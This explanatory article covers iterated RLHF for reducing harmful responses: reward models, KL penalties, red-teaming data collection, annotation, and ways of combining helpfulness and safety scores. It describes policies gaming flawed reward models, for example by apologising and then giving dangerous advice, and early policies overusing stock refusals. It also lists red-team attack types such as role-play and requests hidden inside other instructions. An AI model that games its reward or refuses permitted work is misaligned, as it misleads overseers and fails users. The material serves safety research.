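# Multi-round reinforcement learning from human feedback for reducing harmful responses

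## Why harm-reduction training is repeated in rounds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF to make chat assistants more helpful and less harmful, for instance less likely to explain how to build a weapon or to produce abuse. Many developers repeat the whole cycle several times, collecting new judgements of the latest model each time.

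A less harmful answer does not have to be a refusal. In the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked the company's o3 model for the battery, wiring and current needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. o3 supplied the figures and a parts list, which would help a fireworks technician and a bomb-maker equally. When the researchers asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words, o3 returned a one-line apology, which is safe but no use to the technician. Given the original wording, the later model GPT-5 withheld the numbers but named the safety standards for fireworks displays, directed the user to the manufacturer's data sheet and to certified firing systems, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

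The researchers attribute the difference between o3 and GPT-5 to training. o3 was rewarded for deciding correctly when to refuse, so its behaviour depended on how a request sounded. GPT-5 was penalised for unsafe content in its answers and rewarded for being helpful within that limit. The two models also differ in many other ways, but in a controlled comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, the one trained with the newer method also gave safer answers to ambiguous requests.

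### One round, step by step

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous collection of documents, and nothing in that objective favours a considerate reply over a toxic one. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch, because the model is trained to match the statistics of language but is used to do what a particular person wants.

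Supervised fine-tuning narrows the gap by training the model to imitate good responses that people write to sample prompts. But *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the training objective doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. Imitation also depends on people who can write better than the model. *Llama 2* (Meta, 2023) reports that after 27,540 written examples, the model's own responses were often as good as the handwritten ones, so the team shifted its effort to having people compare responses.

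The fine-tuned model is the first *policy*, a rule that assigns probabilities to responses given a prompt. It generates two responses to the same prompt, and a judge picks the better one on a stated criterion, such as which is less harmful. Researchers adopted comparisons early because people struggle to score responses consistently. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that labellers could not reliably make fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number.

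The comparisons then serve to fit a *reward model*. This is typically another copy of the language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number. The link between those numbers and the judges' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has score $r_A$ and response B has score $r_B$, then

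$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5. Since $e^{-1.5}$ is about 0.22, and 1 divided by 1.22 is about 0.82, the reward model predicts that judges will prefer A 82% of the time. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference between scores has meaning. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

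Fitting means adjusting the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices people made. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the judge picks A and 1.70 if the judge picks B. A confident wrong prediction therefore changes the scores much more than a confident right one.

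Reinforcement learning comes last. The reward model now stands in for the judges, which is the whole economy of the method: Ziegler's team ran two million responses through training for each policy, on the strength of at most some 60,000 human judgements. The policy does not simply chase the score, however. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the training maximises a penalised reward,

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

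Here $\pi$ is the policy being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model (normally the supervised model from which training started), and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference.

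Small changes add up quickly in this term. Suppose a response runs to 200 tokens and the policy has made each of them 10% more probable than the reference did. The whole response is then about 190 million times as probable, and the logarithm of that ratio is 19. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses $\beta = 0.05$ in its experiments. At that value the penalty is 0.95, so the change increases the total reward only if it raises the reward-model score by more than that. The coefficient varies widely in practice. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set it at 0.001, which would cut the penalty in this example to 0.02, and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

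Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's responses varied, whereas maximising reward alone might lead the policy to produce a single type of answer. It also keeps the responses similar to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained.

In each update, the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm compares the penalised reward with an estimate of the policy's usual reward on such a prompt. The update makes the response's tokens more probable in that context if the reward is above the estimate, and less probable if it is below. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), keeps each update small. Many thousands of these updates produce a new policy and complete one *round*.

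A *turn* is one message and its reply, whereas a single training round can include tens of thousands of conversations, each with several turns. Bai and colleagues asked for a comparison at every model reply and got about four per typical conversation. Research on "multi-turn" training is about how a model behaves during a dialogue. Repeating rounds is called "iterated" RLHF, or sometimes "online" RLHF.

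### Why one round is not enough

The reward model is the weak point because its training data came from the old policy, and the updated policy answers differently. The reward model now has to score responses unlike those it was trained on, a problem known as *distribution shift*.

Ackermann and colleagues prove that collecting more data from the first policy does not solve the problem in general. A reward model can seldom reproduce human preferences exactly, so the best fit has small errors on responses the old policy often gives and larger errors on those it rarely gives. After the update, some of the rare responses become common. The best fit for the old policy is then no longer the best fit for the new one, even with unlimited comparisons of old responses. The proof depends on the reward model being imperfect. It would not apply to a model that could match human preferences everywhere,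 given enough data, but nobody has such a model or such data.

Bai and colleagues found that their reward model was less accurate when both responses in a pair had high scores. They give several reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, their scores lie close together, and the early datasets contain few of them. Training pushes the policy towards these high-scoring responses, where the reward model is least reliable. If the reward model overrates some kind of response, training makes that kind more frequent. Past a certain point, the score can keep rising while the responses get worse, a failure known as over-optimisation.

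How much this matters depends on the task. Christiano and colleagues, for example, trained a program to play the video game Pong from comparisons of short clips. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical volleys. A computer made the comparisons from the game's true score, so human error cannot explain this failure. The reward model had learned only part of the game because its clips came from an untrained player.

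Ziegler and colleagues tested the same thing on language. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time over one whose reward model had learned only from the original model's output. For continuing a passage in a cheerful or descriptive style, fresh comparisons made no real difference. They suggest that the style tasks needed very little data. Avoiding harm seems more like summarisation because harmful requests vary so widely, but the experiment did not test this.

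*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) reports that reward models become less accurate under distribution shift, and that they are overconfident about responses slightly different from their training data but well calibrated on very different ones. This is a problem because a policy trained with a KL penalty tends to produce slightly different responses. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), therefore advises developers to judge a policy by independent tests and not only by the reward model used to train it.

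New human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. A cheaper option, used by Ackermann and colleagues, is to reuse the old comparisons, giving more weight to those whose responses the new policy would be likely to produce. In one summarisation test, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from about 60% to 72%, as judged by a larger reward model. But about two thirds of that gain also appeared when they left the reward model unchanged and only moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy. These were single runs, and they leave open how much reweighting alone can achieve. Reweighting also adds no human judgements of new responses.

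A new round of training can restore the reward model's accuracy on the responses the policy now produces. The latest policy generates responses, people compare them, and a reward model is fitted to the enlarged dataset. *Llama 2* recommends gathering comparisons on the latest version of the model before each new round of tuning, because the reward model's accuracy can otherwise degrade quickly.

Two rounds may not be enough either, because each round corrects only the reward model errors that the policy has been exploiting. Suppose the first reward model has learned that harmless responses tend to open with an apology. The policy may then learn to apologise and give the dangerous instructions anyway. Judges in the second round mark such responses down, so the new reward model stops rewarding them. But it will have some other flaw, perhaps giving high scores to the same instructions inside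 a short story, and further training will tend to exploit it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that over-optimisation shrank from round to round in simulations that used a large reward model in place of human judges. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

This process cannot correct some errors. Judges can only correct what the policy shows them. If the reward model underrates a good kind of answer, such as the one that withholds the firing circuit but helps the technician, the policy may stop producing it, and then no comparison will correct the mistake. Fresh data also don't correct the judges' own errors. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers that ended up mostly copying whole sentences, possibly because labellers were using copying as a quick check for accuracy.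 Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining can even entrench a shared error, since the policy generates the reward model's next training data.

### Where the method came from

The method predates chat assistants. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it in 2017 for Atari games and simulated robots. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, using less than an hour of human time, and already concluded that feedback has to continue during training. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models, with a KL penalty taken from earlier work on dialogue. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summaries at larger scale. People preferred their model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model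 ten times its size trained only to imitate examples.

Assistants followed in 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT using imitation, a reward model and then PPO. They note that the last two steps can be repeated indefinitely, but most of their comparisons still came from supervised models. That same year, Anthropic added harmlessness as a separate target for its assistant and had crowdworkers try to provoke bad behaviour. It also moved to roughly weekly updates, although the comparisons from that weekly phase covered only helpfulness. In 2023 Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2, using more than a million comparisons of helpfulness and safety. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) describe repeated retraining of the reward model as the norm in leading systems.

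## Collecting prompts and human judgements

A reward model can learn what people consider harmful only if the policy sometimes gives harmful or borderline answers. Everyday requests seldom produce such answers, so each round needs prompts that do. Researchers also have to decide which versions of the model will answer, what annotators will judge, and how to check the labels. Anthropic, Meta and a group at Peking University made these decisions differently in 2022 and 2023, which affected what the models could learn.

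### Writing prompts that draw out harm

In *red-teaming*, people write prompts meant to draw harmful responses from a model, in order to find and fix failures. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and told them to "make the AI behave badly", with a short list of example topics but no definition of harm. Before each attack, the worker wrote a brief description of the plan. The worker then held a conversation of about four turns, without knowing which of several models was replying. At every turn the model offered two replies, and the worker chose the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

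Offering two replies to each message supplied comparisons for the reward model. It also doubled the chances of catching bad behaviour, because a model's replies to the same message vary.

About 50 workers produced 80% of the attacks, and the resulting collection had gaps. Anthropic paid most workers by the task, and some saved time by reusing a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another. Others asked how to make bombs or methamphetamine, and the researchers didn't know whether these workers had the expertise to judge the answers. Nobody tried to obtain harmful computer code, although the models had learned some Python. When the researchers attacked the models themselves, they found that the RLHF-trained model would produce offensive material if they asked it to play a malevolent character, a method missing from the crowd's data.

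Meta's annotators also wrote their own prompts, and for safety data Meta instructed them to concentrate on adversarial ones. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University instead took most of the first-round prompts for *Safe RLHF* from public safety datasets, including the attacks that Ganguli's team had released.

A fixed list of prompts becomes less useful as training proceeds, because prompts that draw only safe replies give no new examples of harm. After the first round of Safe RLHF, the policy answered many of the old safety prompts harmlessly, so before the second and third rounds the researchers attacked the latest policy themselves and added the prompts that drew harmful replies. They also used a tenth of the prompts from each set of attacks for evaluation.

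Some successful attacks assigned the model a role. Others asked it to argue for something harmful, such as restricting access to education, or hid a harmful request inside another instruction. One asked for a Python program that would use race to decide whether someone was a good government official, and the first-round policy wrote it.

In other cases, the policy refused and gave harmful information in the same answer. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, the first-round policy refused, then discussed concealed knives and semi-automatic guns, and then refused again. Dai and colleagues regard such answers as an intermediate stage in learning to be both helpful and harmless. They are also real examples of the apology followed by dangerous advice that a second round of judgements is supposed to correct. The third-round policy's answer to the same prompt contained no weapon advice, though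 its legal explanation was muddled.

The weekly updates in Anthropic's 2022 training added only comparisons of helpfulness. Ganguli's team did attack RLHF-trained models, but to measure how well they resisted. The policy therefore never received corrections for harmful behavior it had learned during RLHF.

### Choosing which models answer

A comparison is informative only if the two replies differ in some way that matters. Meta drew the two replies from two variants of its model and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Later in their project, Bai and colleagues often deployed several versions of their model at once, partly to offset the loss of variety that reinforcement learning can cause.

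Safe RLHF used the most recent policy to generate three to six different replies to each prompt, at temperatures from nearly zero to 1.2. Annotators then compared every possible pair. Three replies give three pairs and six give fifteen, so a few extra replies add many comparisons, although these are not independent evidence.

High temperatures add randomness, which can produce garbled text. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a successor project at Peking University, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) generated one reply at the default settings and ten more at a higher temperature. They filtered out the garbled replies and kept good ones that differed from each other. This cut the amount of garbled or unclear text by 32% compared with an earlier dataset from the same group.

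### Three ways to ask about harm

Anthropic asked its red-teamers to pick the more harmful reply. Picking the worse reply ranks a single pair just as well as picking the better one, but it changes later turns because the chosen reply becomes part of the conversation. By the third turn, both new replies follow two earlier ones that the worker chose as more harmful. The data therefore contain many conversations that get steadily worse and few in which the assistant handles a hostile user well.

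Bai and colleagues wanted a model that could act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. The model learned from their data what to avoid, but after the first turn the data gave no guidance on how to respond this way. The model could score well by simply refusing, and some early policies overused stock responses to sensitive questions.

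In early trials, Anthropic asked workers to provoke harmful behaviour but choose the least harmful reply. Some workers found this combination confusing and made mistakes. The researchers still recommended that future projects ask workers to choose the best reply, with clearer instructions.

Meta collected helpfulness and safety judgements separately, with different guidelines for each. *Llama 2* reports that annotators chose between two replies and marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. For the safety data, Meta also recorded whether each reply was safe. In 18% of the pairs only the preferred reply was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was.

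These labels show whether the preferred reply was safe, which a comparison alone cannot. In 35% of pairs, both replies were unsafe, so the preferred one was only less bad. In another 47%, both were safe, so the comparison shows which of two acceptable answers people prefer, guidance that Anthropic's protocol made scarce. Meta excluded every pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, because it believed that people would also prefer safer responses. This makes the training data more consistent, but it also removes any cases in which annotators deliberately preferred the unsafe reply.

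Safe RLHF split the task further. Annotators first checked each reply, together with its prompt, against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime, self-harm and animal abuse. A reply counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Annotators then ranked the replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness, while a refusal that mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness.

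A single ranking would force each annotator to decide how much weight to give the two qualities, and people would probably weigh them differently. However, early consultations suggested that crowdworkers might struggle with the artificial distinction between the two, so the researchers wrote two guides, one on the harm categories and one on the rankings.

Researchers who write a list of categories also decide what counts as harmful, which Anthropic left to its workers. One of the 14 categories is "Controversial Topics, Politics", which many people would not consider harmful in itself. Ji and colleagues expanded the list to 19 categories and added three levels of severity. Minor harm is brief, and the person affected can recover without help. Moderate harm usually involves breaking the law and requires professional or government intervention. Severe harm has widespread and lasting effects,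 often on whole groups. The researchers found that finer categories overlap more. For example, the labels for economic crime and white-collar crime had a correlation of 0.55.

*SHARD* (2026), which proposes another safety-training method, still uses separate questions for helpfulness and harmlessness. Three crowdworkers compared two replies to each of 50 prompts, choosing the more helpful one and the more harmless one. They could declare a tie on either question.

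### Selecting annotators and checking their work

Bai and colleagues selected annotators by how well they wrote. They identified about 20 crowdworkers who together produced about 80% of the data, and looked at how sophisticated and varied these workers' conversations were. They conjectured that people who wrote well and held interesting discussions would also judge replies well. They did not screen anyone for agreement with the researchers, and hoped that a large and diverse dataset would make up for individual errors.

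Safe RLHF hired a local annotation company so that the researchers could meet its managers in person and oversee the work. About 200 candidates took a test, and the researchers kept the 70 who showed good English and agreed with them on at least 90% of the answers. The company's quality team reviewed each finished batch, and then the researchers inspected at least 10% of it. They accepted the batch if agreement in this sample reached 90%, and rejecting one required the approval of two researchers.

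The reliability of such a check depends on the sample size. Suppose the researchers would disagree with 20 of the 100 labels in a batch. If they inspected ten at random, the sample would still reach 90% agreement more than a third of the time. The researchers decided against requiring full agreement, partly because it could introduce their own biases into the data.

The published agreement figures come from several kinds of comparison. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

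| Source | Whose judgements | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and crowdworkers | Which reply is better | about 63% |
| Ganguli and colleagues | The attacker and three reviewers | Attack success, from 0 to 4 | kappa 0.32 |
| Ganguli and colleagues | The attacker and three reviewers | Successful or not | kappa 0.49 |
| Dai and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Helpfulness, asked separately | 69.00% |
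| Dai and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Safety, asked separately | 66.53% |
| Dai and colleagues | Crowdworkers | One overall preference | 61.65% |
| *SHARD* | Three crowdworkers | Which reply is more helpful, ties allowed | kappa 0.48 |

The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers is low, since choosing between two replies at random would produce 50% agreement. If every pair had a correct answer and the two groups made mistakes independently and equally often, each group would be right about 75% of the time. Anthropic measured agreement on only about 320 pairs, and the researchers suspected that this sample was unrepresentative because their reward model also scored several percentage points lower on it than on the full test set.

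The Safe RLHF figures measure how consistently crowdworkers judged the same first-round replies. Asking about helpfulness and safety separately raised agreement by about seven percentage points for helpfulness and five for safety. This supports the idea that a single scale mixes two decisions, but crowdworkers still disagreed on about a third of the safety comparisons. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because annotators can make the same mistake.

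Dai and colleagues report a larger gap in their own inspections. They approved at least 90% of the labels when annotators answered separate questions, but less than 80% when annotators gave a single preference. The 90% is hard to reconcile with the reported 66% to 69% agreement between crowdworkers, because two people who each match the researchers on 90% of the same questions must match each other on at least 80%. The inspections may have covered different labels, or the researchers may have approved any answer that seemed defensible. In either case, the approval rate does not show that crowdworkers made the same judgement the researchers would have made independently in 90% of comparisons.

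Some disagreement comes from close cases. Ganguli's reviewers agreed more about whether an attack had succeeded than about how well. *Llama 2* reports higher agreement on pairs whose replies were clearly different. Meta's safety reward model predicted 94% of the annotators' choices when they had rated one reply significantly better, but only 55% when the difference was negligible or they were unsure. Bai and colleagues handled close cases by dropping every comparison in which the worker expressed the weakest available preference.

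The annotators may change between rounds along with the model. Anthropic's workforce changed over time, and the researchers expected that its quality had improved. Some of the apparent progress from one round to the next could therefore come from better judgements.

### Exposure to disturbing material

Safety annotation requires people to read harmful responses. More than half of the reply pairs in Meta's safety data contained at least one unsafe reply. Anthropic warned its red-teamers about upsetting content, encouraged them to choose topics they could tolerate, and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task.

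Reviewers faced a different risk because they had to read harmful conversations that other people had started. Ganguli and colleagues consulted online content moderation professionals and built a preview that let reviewers see a little of the text and skip the rest. They also limited the task to workers from the hiring platform Upwork and set up a chat channel where they could talk to each other and to the research staff. Safe RLHF's annotators worked eight-hour days with weekends off, and the organisers held regular in-person meetings to reduce stress.

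There is little evidence that such measures work. Anthropic sent its reviewers a well-being survey after ten tasks, and they generally reported few negative emotions and more positive ones. Some said the work was fun. But the survey was optional, it came from the team that employed them, and it would have missed anyone who stopped before the tenth task. Ganguli's team reviewed only 1,000 conversations in this way, so the results are little evidence of how months of full-time annotation would affect reviewers.

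### Whose judgement of harm

Screening and guidelines can reduce careless errors, but attentive annotators also disagree about harm. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), several annotators rated each of 225 prompts on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. When two annotators differed, they usually chose neighbouring categories. Even a one-category difference can change a yes-or-no safety label, because the two middle categories are "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful".

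*PluriHarms* (2026) focuses on such contested cases, with 100 people rating 150 prompts. Annotators gave higher harm ratings when the dangers were imminent and tangible. Some of the disagreement was systematic and depended on annotators' education, their experience of toxicity, and how these traits interacted with the content of the prompt. Adding more annotators of the same kind would make the average rating more stable, but would not show how people with different experiences judge the prompts.

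Early projects recruited narrow groups of people. Of the 115 red-teamers who completed Anthropic's demographic survey, about two thirds had at least a college degree, twice the proportion in the US population. Safe RLHF recruited through one local company and kept only people who agreed with the researchers' answer key.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether such choices affect the trained model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to gender-related prompts. Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did. The researchers then trained seven small and medium-sized models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. Models trained on women's ratings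 produced slightly less toxic text, scoring 0.035 lower for toxicity on average.

But gender explains only a small part of the disagreement. Women disagreed among themselves about as much as men did, so most of the variation would remain even if the two groups were balanced. Developers still have to decide what to do when individual ratings conflict.

The method of combining conflicting ratings had a larger effect in the same study. Training on every individual rating reduced the toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.158 when Ali and colleagues used the majority vote and 0.039 when they kept only unanimous ratings. The amount of data may explain part of the difference, because raters disagreed on about 85% of the replies and requiring unanimity discards most of the dataset. But averaging the ratings, which also leaves a single number for each reply, reduced the score by 0.229, which suggests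 that minority ratings carry useful information. Majority voting also suited this dataset poorly because, with about three raters per reply and five possible scores, there was often no majority.

The result is promising for developers who now discard disagreement, but it comes from one narrow set of prompts and a single round of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the outputs, and its scores matched expert judgements 85% of the time. The experiment measured only how far toxicity fell, and a group that already considers a reply harmless might not see making it less toxic as an improvement.

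The wording of the question matters too, since "more harmful" does not specify harmful to whom. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked annotators to rate how harmful each AI-generated image was to them and, separately, how harmful other people would find it. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), which also asked both questions about AI-generated images, women gave higher average ratings than men on both, and annotators agreed more about harm to others than about harm to themselves. Text annotators may answer differently, but if the instruction does not specify whose harm to judge, one annotator may report a personal reaction while another predicts the public's.

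## Combining helpfulness and harmlessness into one training signal

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each response, but annotators judge both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. In 2022 and 2023, developers combined the two in four ways: fitting one reward model to both kinds of comparison, taking a weighted sum of two scores, switching between two scores, and maximising one score while limiting the other. The choice affects how harmful a response can be before training stops making that response more likely.

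### One reward model for both qualities

Anthropic's 2022 assistant had a single reward model. Bai and colleagues pooled their helpfulness comparisons with the red-teaming comparisons, counting the less harmful reply as the preferred one, and fitted one score $r$ to all of them:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{D_{\text{help}}\,\cup\,D_{\text{harm}}} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred reply to prompt $x$, $y^-$ is the other reply, and $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry formula for turning a score difference into a probability.

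This design sets the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness indirectly, through the training data, so nobody has to specify it. Each worker judged one quality at a time, so no comparison shows how to weigh one against the other. The reward model can still learn to score cautious responses higher when a prompt looks like an attack and complete responses higher when it does not. When a request resembles both an attack and an ordinary question, as the fireworks technician's does, the response that scores higher depends on the training data. To change the balance, developers have to change the proportions of the two kinds of data and retrain the reward model. In Anthropic's released data, helpfulness comparisons outnumber harmlessness comparisons by nearly three to one.

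Dai and colleagues tested a related design by training a policy on their crowdworkers' single overall preferences. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than under their own method, Safe RLHF. Unlike these crowdworkers, Anthropic's never had to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, but both designs fix the balance between the two before reinforcement learning starts.

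### A fixed weight

If developers fit two models, a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harm, they can set the balance later:

$$R_\nu(x,y) = R(x,y) - \nu\, C(x,y)$$

The weight $\nu$ is the number of units of helpfulness needed to offset one unit of harm. Changing it requires a new reinforcement learning run but no new judgements. It is hard to choose because neither scale has natural units. A weight that works well early in training may also work poorly later. A high weight is useful while half the responses are harmful, but once few are, it mostly encourages extra caution.

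### Llama 2's switch

Meta fitted separate helpfulness and safety reward models for Llama 2, both with scores between 0 and 1, and used one or the other depending on the case:

$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ has a risk tag or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta's team tagged the prompts that might draw unsafe responses and used only the safety score $R_s$ as the reward for them. For other prompts, the reward was the helpfulness score $R_h$, unless the response's safety score fell below a threshold, in which case the reward was again $R_s$. The team then converted the chosen score to log-odds and rescaled it, which made training more stable and balanced the reward against the KL penalty.

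Meta argued for two models because a single one would have to judge the quality of an answer and also tell adversarial prompts from innocent ones. Its tests only partly support this. On comparisons of safety, the safety model predicted 64.5% of annotators' choices, slightly more than the helpfulness model's 62.8%. The gap was wider on comparisons of helpfulness, where the helpfulness model predicted 63.2% and the safety model 56.2%. Using separate models seems to have mattered more for judging helpfulness than for judging harm, although Meta trained each model on some data of the other kind.

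On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that the 0.15 threshold flagged were unsafe (its precision), and it flagged 55% of all unsafe responses (its recall). For every 100 unsafe responses, it missed 45 and wrongly flagged about seven safe ones.

Missing an unsafe response has no effect on tagged prompts, where the safety score is used anyway. On an untagged prompt, a missed response receives the helpfulness score, which may be very high for a clear, detailed, dangerous answer. The threshold is therefore weakest on the prompts where Meta relied on it most, those that look innocent but draw an unsafe reply. The recall of 0.55 was also measured on safety data, for which annotators wrote mainly adversarial prompts, and it may differ on ordinary prompts.

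The switch also makes the reward jump at the threshold. Suppose a response to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.90. Its reward is 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, but 0.90 if its safety score is 0.16. Above the threshold, a higher safety score doesn't increase the reward.

### A limit on cost

Safe RLHF treats harm as a limit to respect while helpfulness rises. Dai and colleagues first write the goal in its strict form: maximise the average reward, subject to $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every prompt and every response the policy might give. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee something about every possible response, so they replace the strict limit with a limit on the average:

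$$\max_\theta J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le 0$$

$$J_R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)], \qquad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters, and the averages are over prompts and the policy's own responses. The constant $d$ sets how strict the limit on average cost is. The researchers required an average cost of at most 0 in the first round and at most −3 in the second and third.

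A limit at zero is useful only if zero means something, and comparisons fix only the differences between scores. Safe RLHF therefore fits the cost model with a two-part loss that also uses the annotators' safe and unsafe labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_w C(x,y_w)) + \log\sigma(s_l C(x,y_l))\big]$$

In this formula, $y_w$ is the more harmful of the two responses, and $s$ is +1 for a response that annotators labelled unsafe and −1 for a safe one. The first part is the usual comparison loss, which ranks the responses. The second part pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe ones below it. Dai and colleagues interpret this second part as comparing each response with an imaginary one on the boundary, whose cost is zero.

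If annotators labelled two responses unsafe and the cost model scores them 3 and 1, the first part of the loss is 0.13 and the second is 0.36, for a total of 0.49. If the model scores them −1 and −3 instead, the first part is still 0.13 because the order and the gap are the same. The second part rises to 4.36 because both scores are now negative, and unsafe responses should score above zero.

The cost model gave the correct sign to 96% of test responses in the first round and to about 85% in the second and third. It ordered about three quarters of the pairs correctly in every round. The limits in the later rounds therefore relied on a model that misclassified roughly one response in seven.

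#### From a limit to a moving price

Gradient methods can't enforce a limit directly, so Dai and colleagues use the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a price $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier:

$$L(\theta,\lambda) = J_R(\theta) - \lambda J_C(\theta), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, $J_C$ is positive, and the opponent can push $L$ down without end by raising $\lambda$. If the average cost is below the limit, $J_C$ is negative, so any positive $\lambda$ would raise $L$. The opponent's best choice is then $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $J_R$. A policy that does as well as possible against this opponent must respect the limit and, among policies that do, have the highest average reward. The constrained problem has become

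$$\max_\theta \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \big[J_R(\theta) - \lambda J_C(\theta)\big]$$

Training alternates between the two sides. While $\lambda$ stays still, the constant $d$ has no effect on the policy's update, and each response in effect earns

$$\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda C(x,y)}{1+\lambda}$$

This is the weighted sum again, with $\lambda$ in place of $\nu$. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ stops the updates from growing as $\lambda$ increases. The researchers also put half of the KL penalty into the reward and half into the cost, so the penalty's strength after the division doesn't depend on $\lambda$.

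The multiplier then moves the way the opponent would move it. Taking the step on its logarithm keeps it positive. The slope of $\lambda J_C$ with respect to $\ln\lambda$ is $\lambda J_C$, so with a step size $\alpha$ the rule is

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k)$$

The following two updates use the third round's settings of $\lambda_0 = 1$, $\alpha = 0.04$ and $d = 3$. The average costs are invented.

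1. The average cost is 2, so $J_C = 2 + 3 = 5$. Then $\ln\lambda_1 = 0 + 0.04 \times 1 \times 5 = 0.20$, and $\lambda_1 = 1.22$. The weight on harm, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, rises from 50% to 55%.
2. The policy becomes safer and the average cost falls to −4, so $J_C = -4 + 3 = -1$. Then $\ln\lambda_2 = 0.20 - 0.04 \times 1.22 \times 1 = 0.151$, and $\lambda_2 = 1.16$. The weight on harm drops to 54%.

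The penalty weight rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. In practice, it reacts with a delay because the researchers estimate $J_C$ from a moving average of recent costs.

### The same two responses under each design

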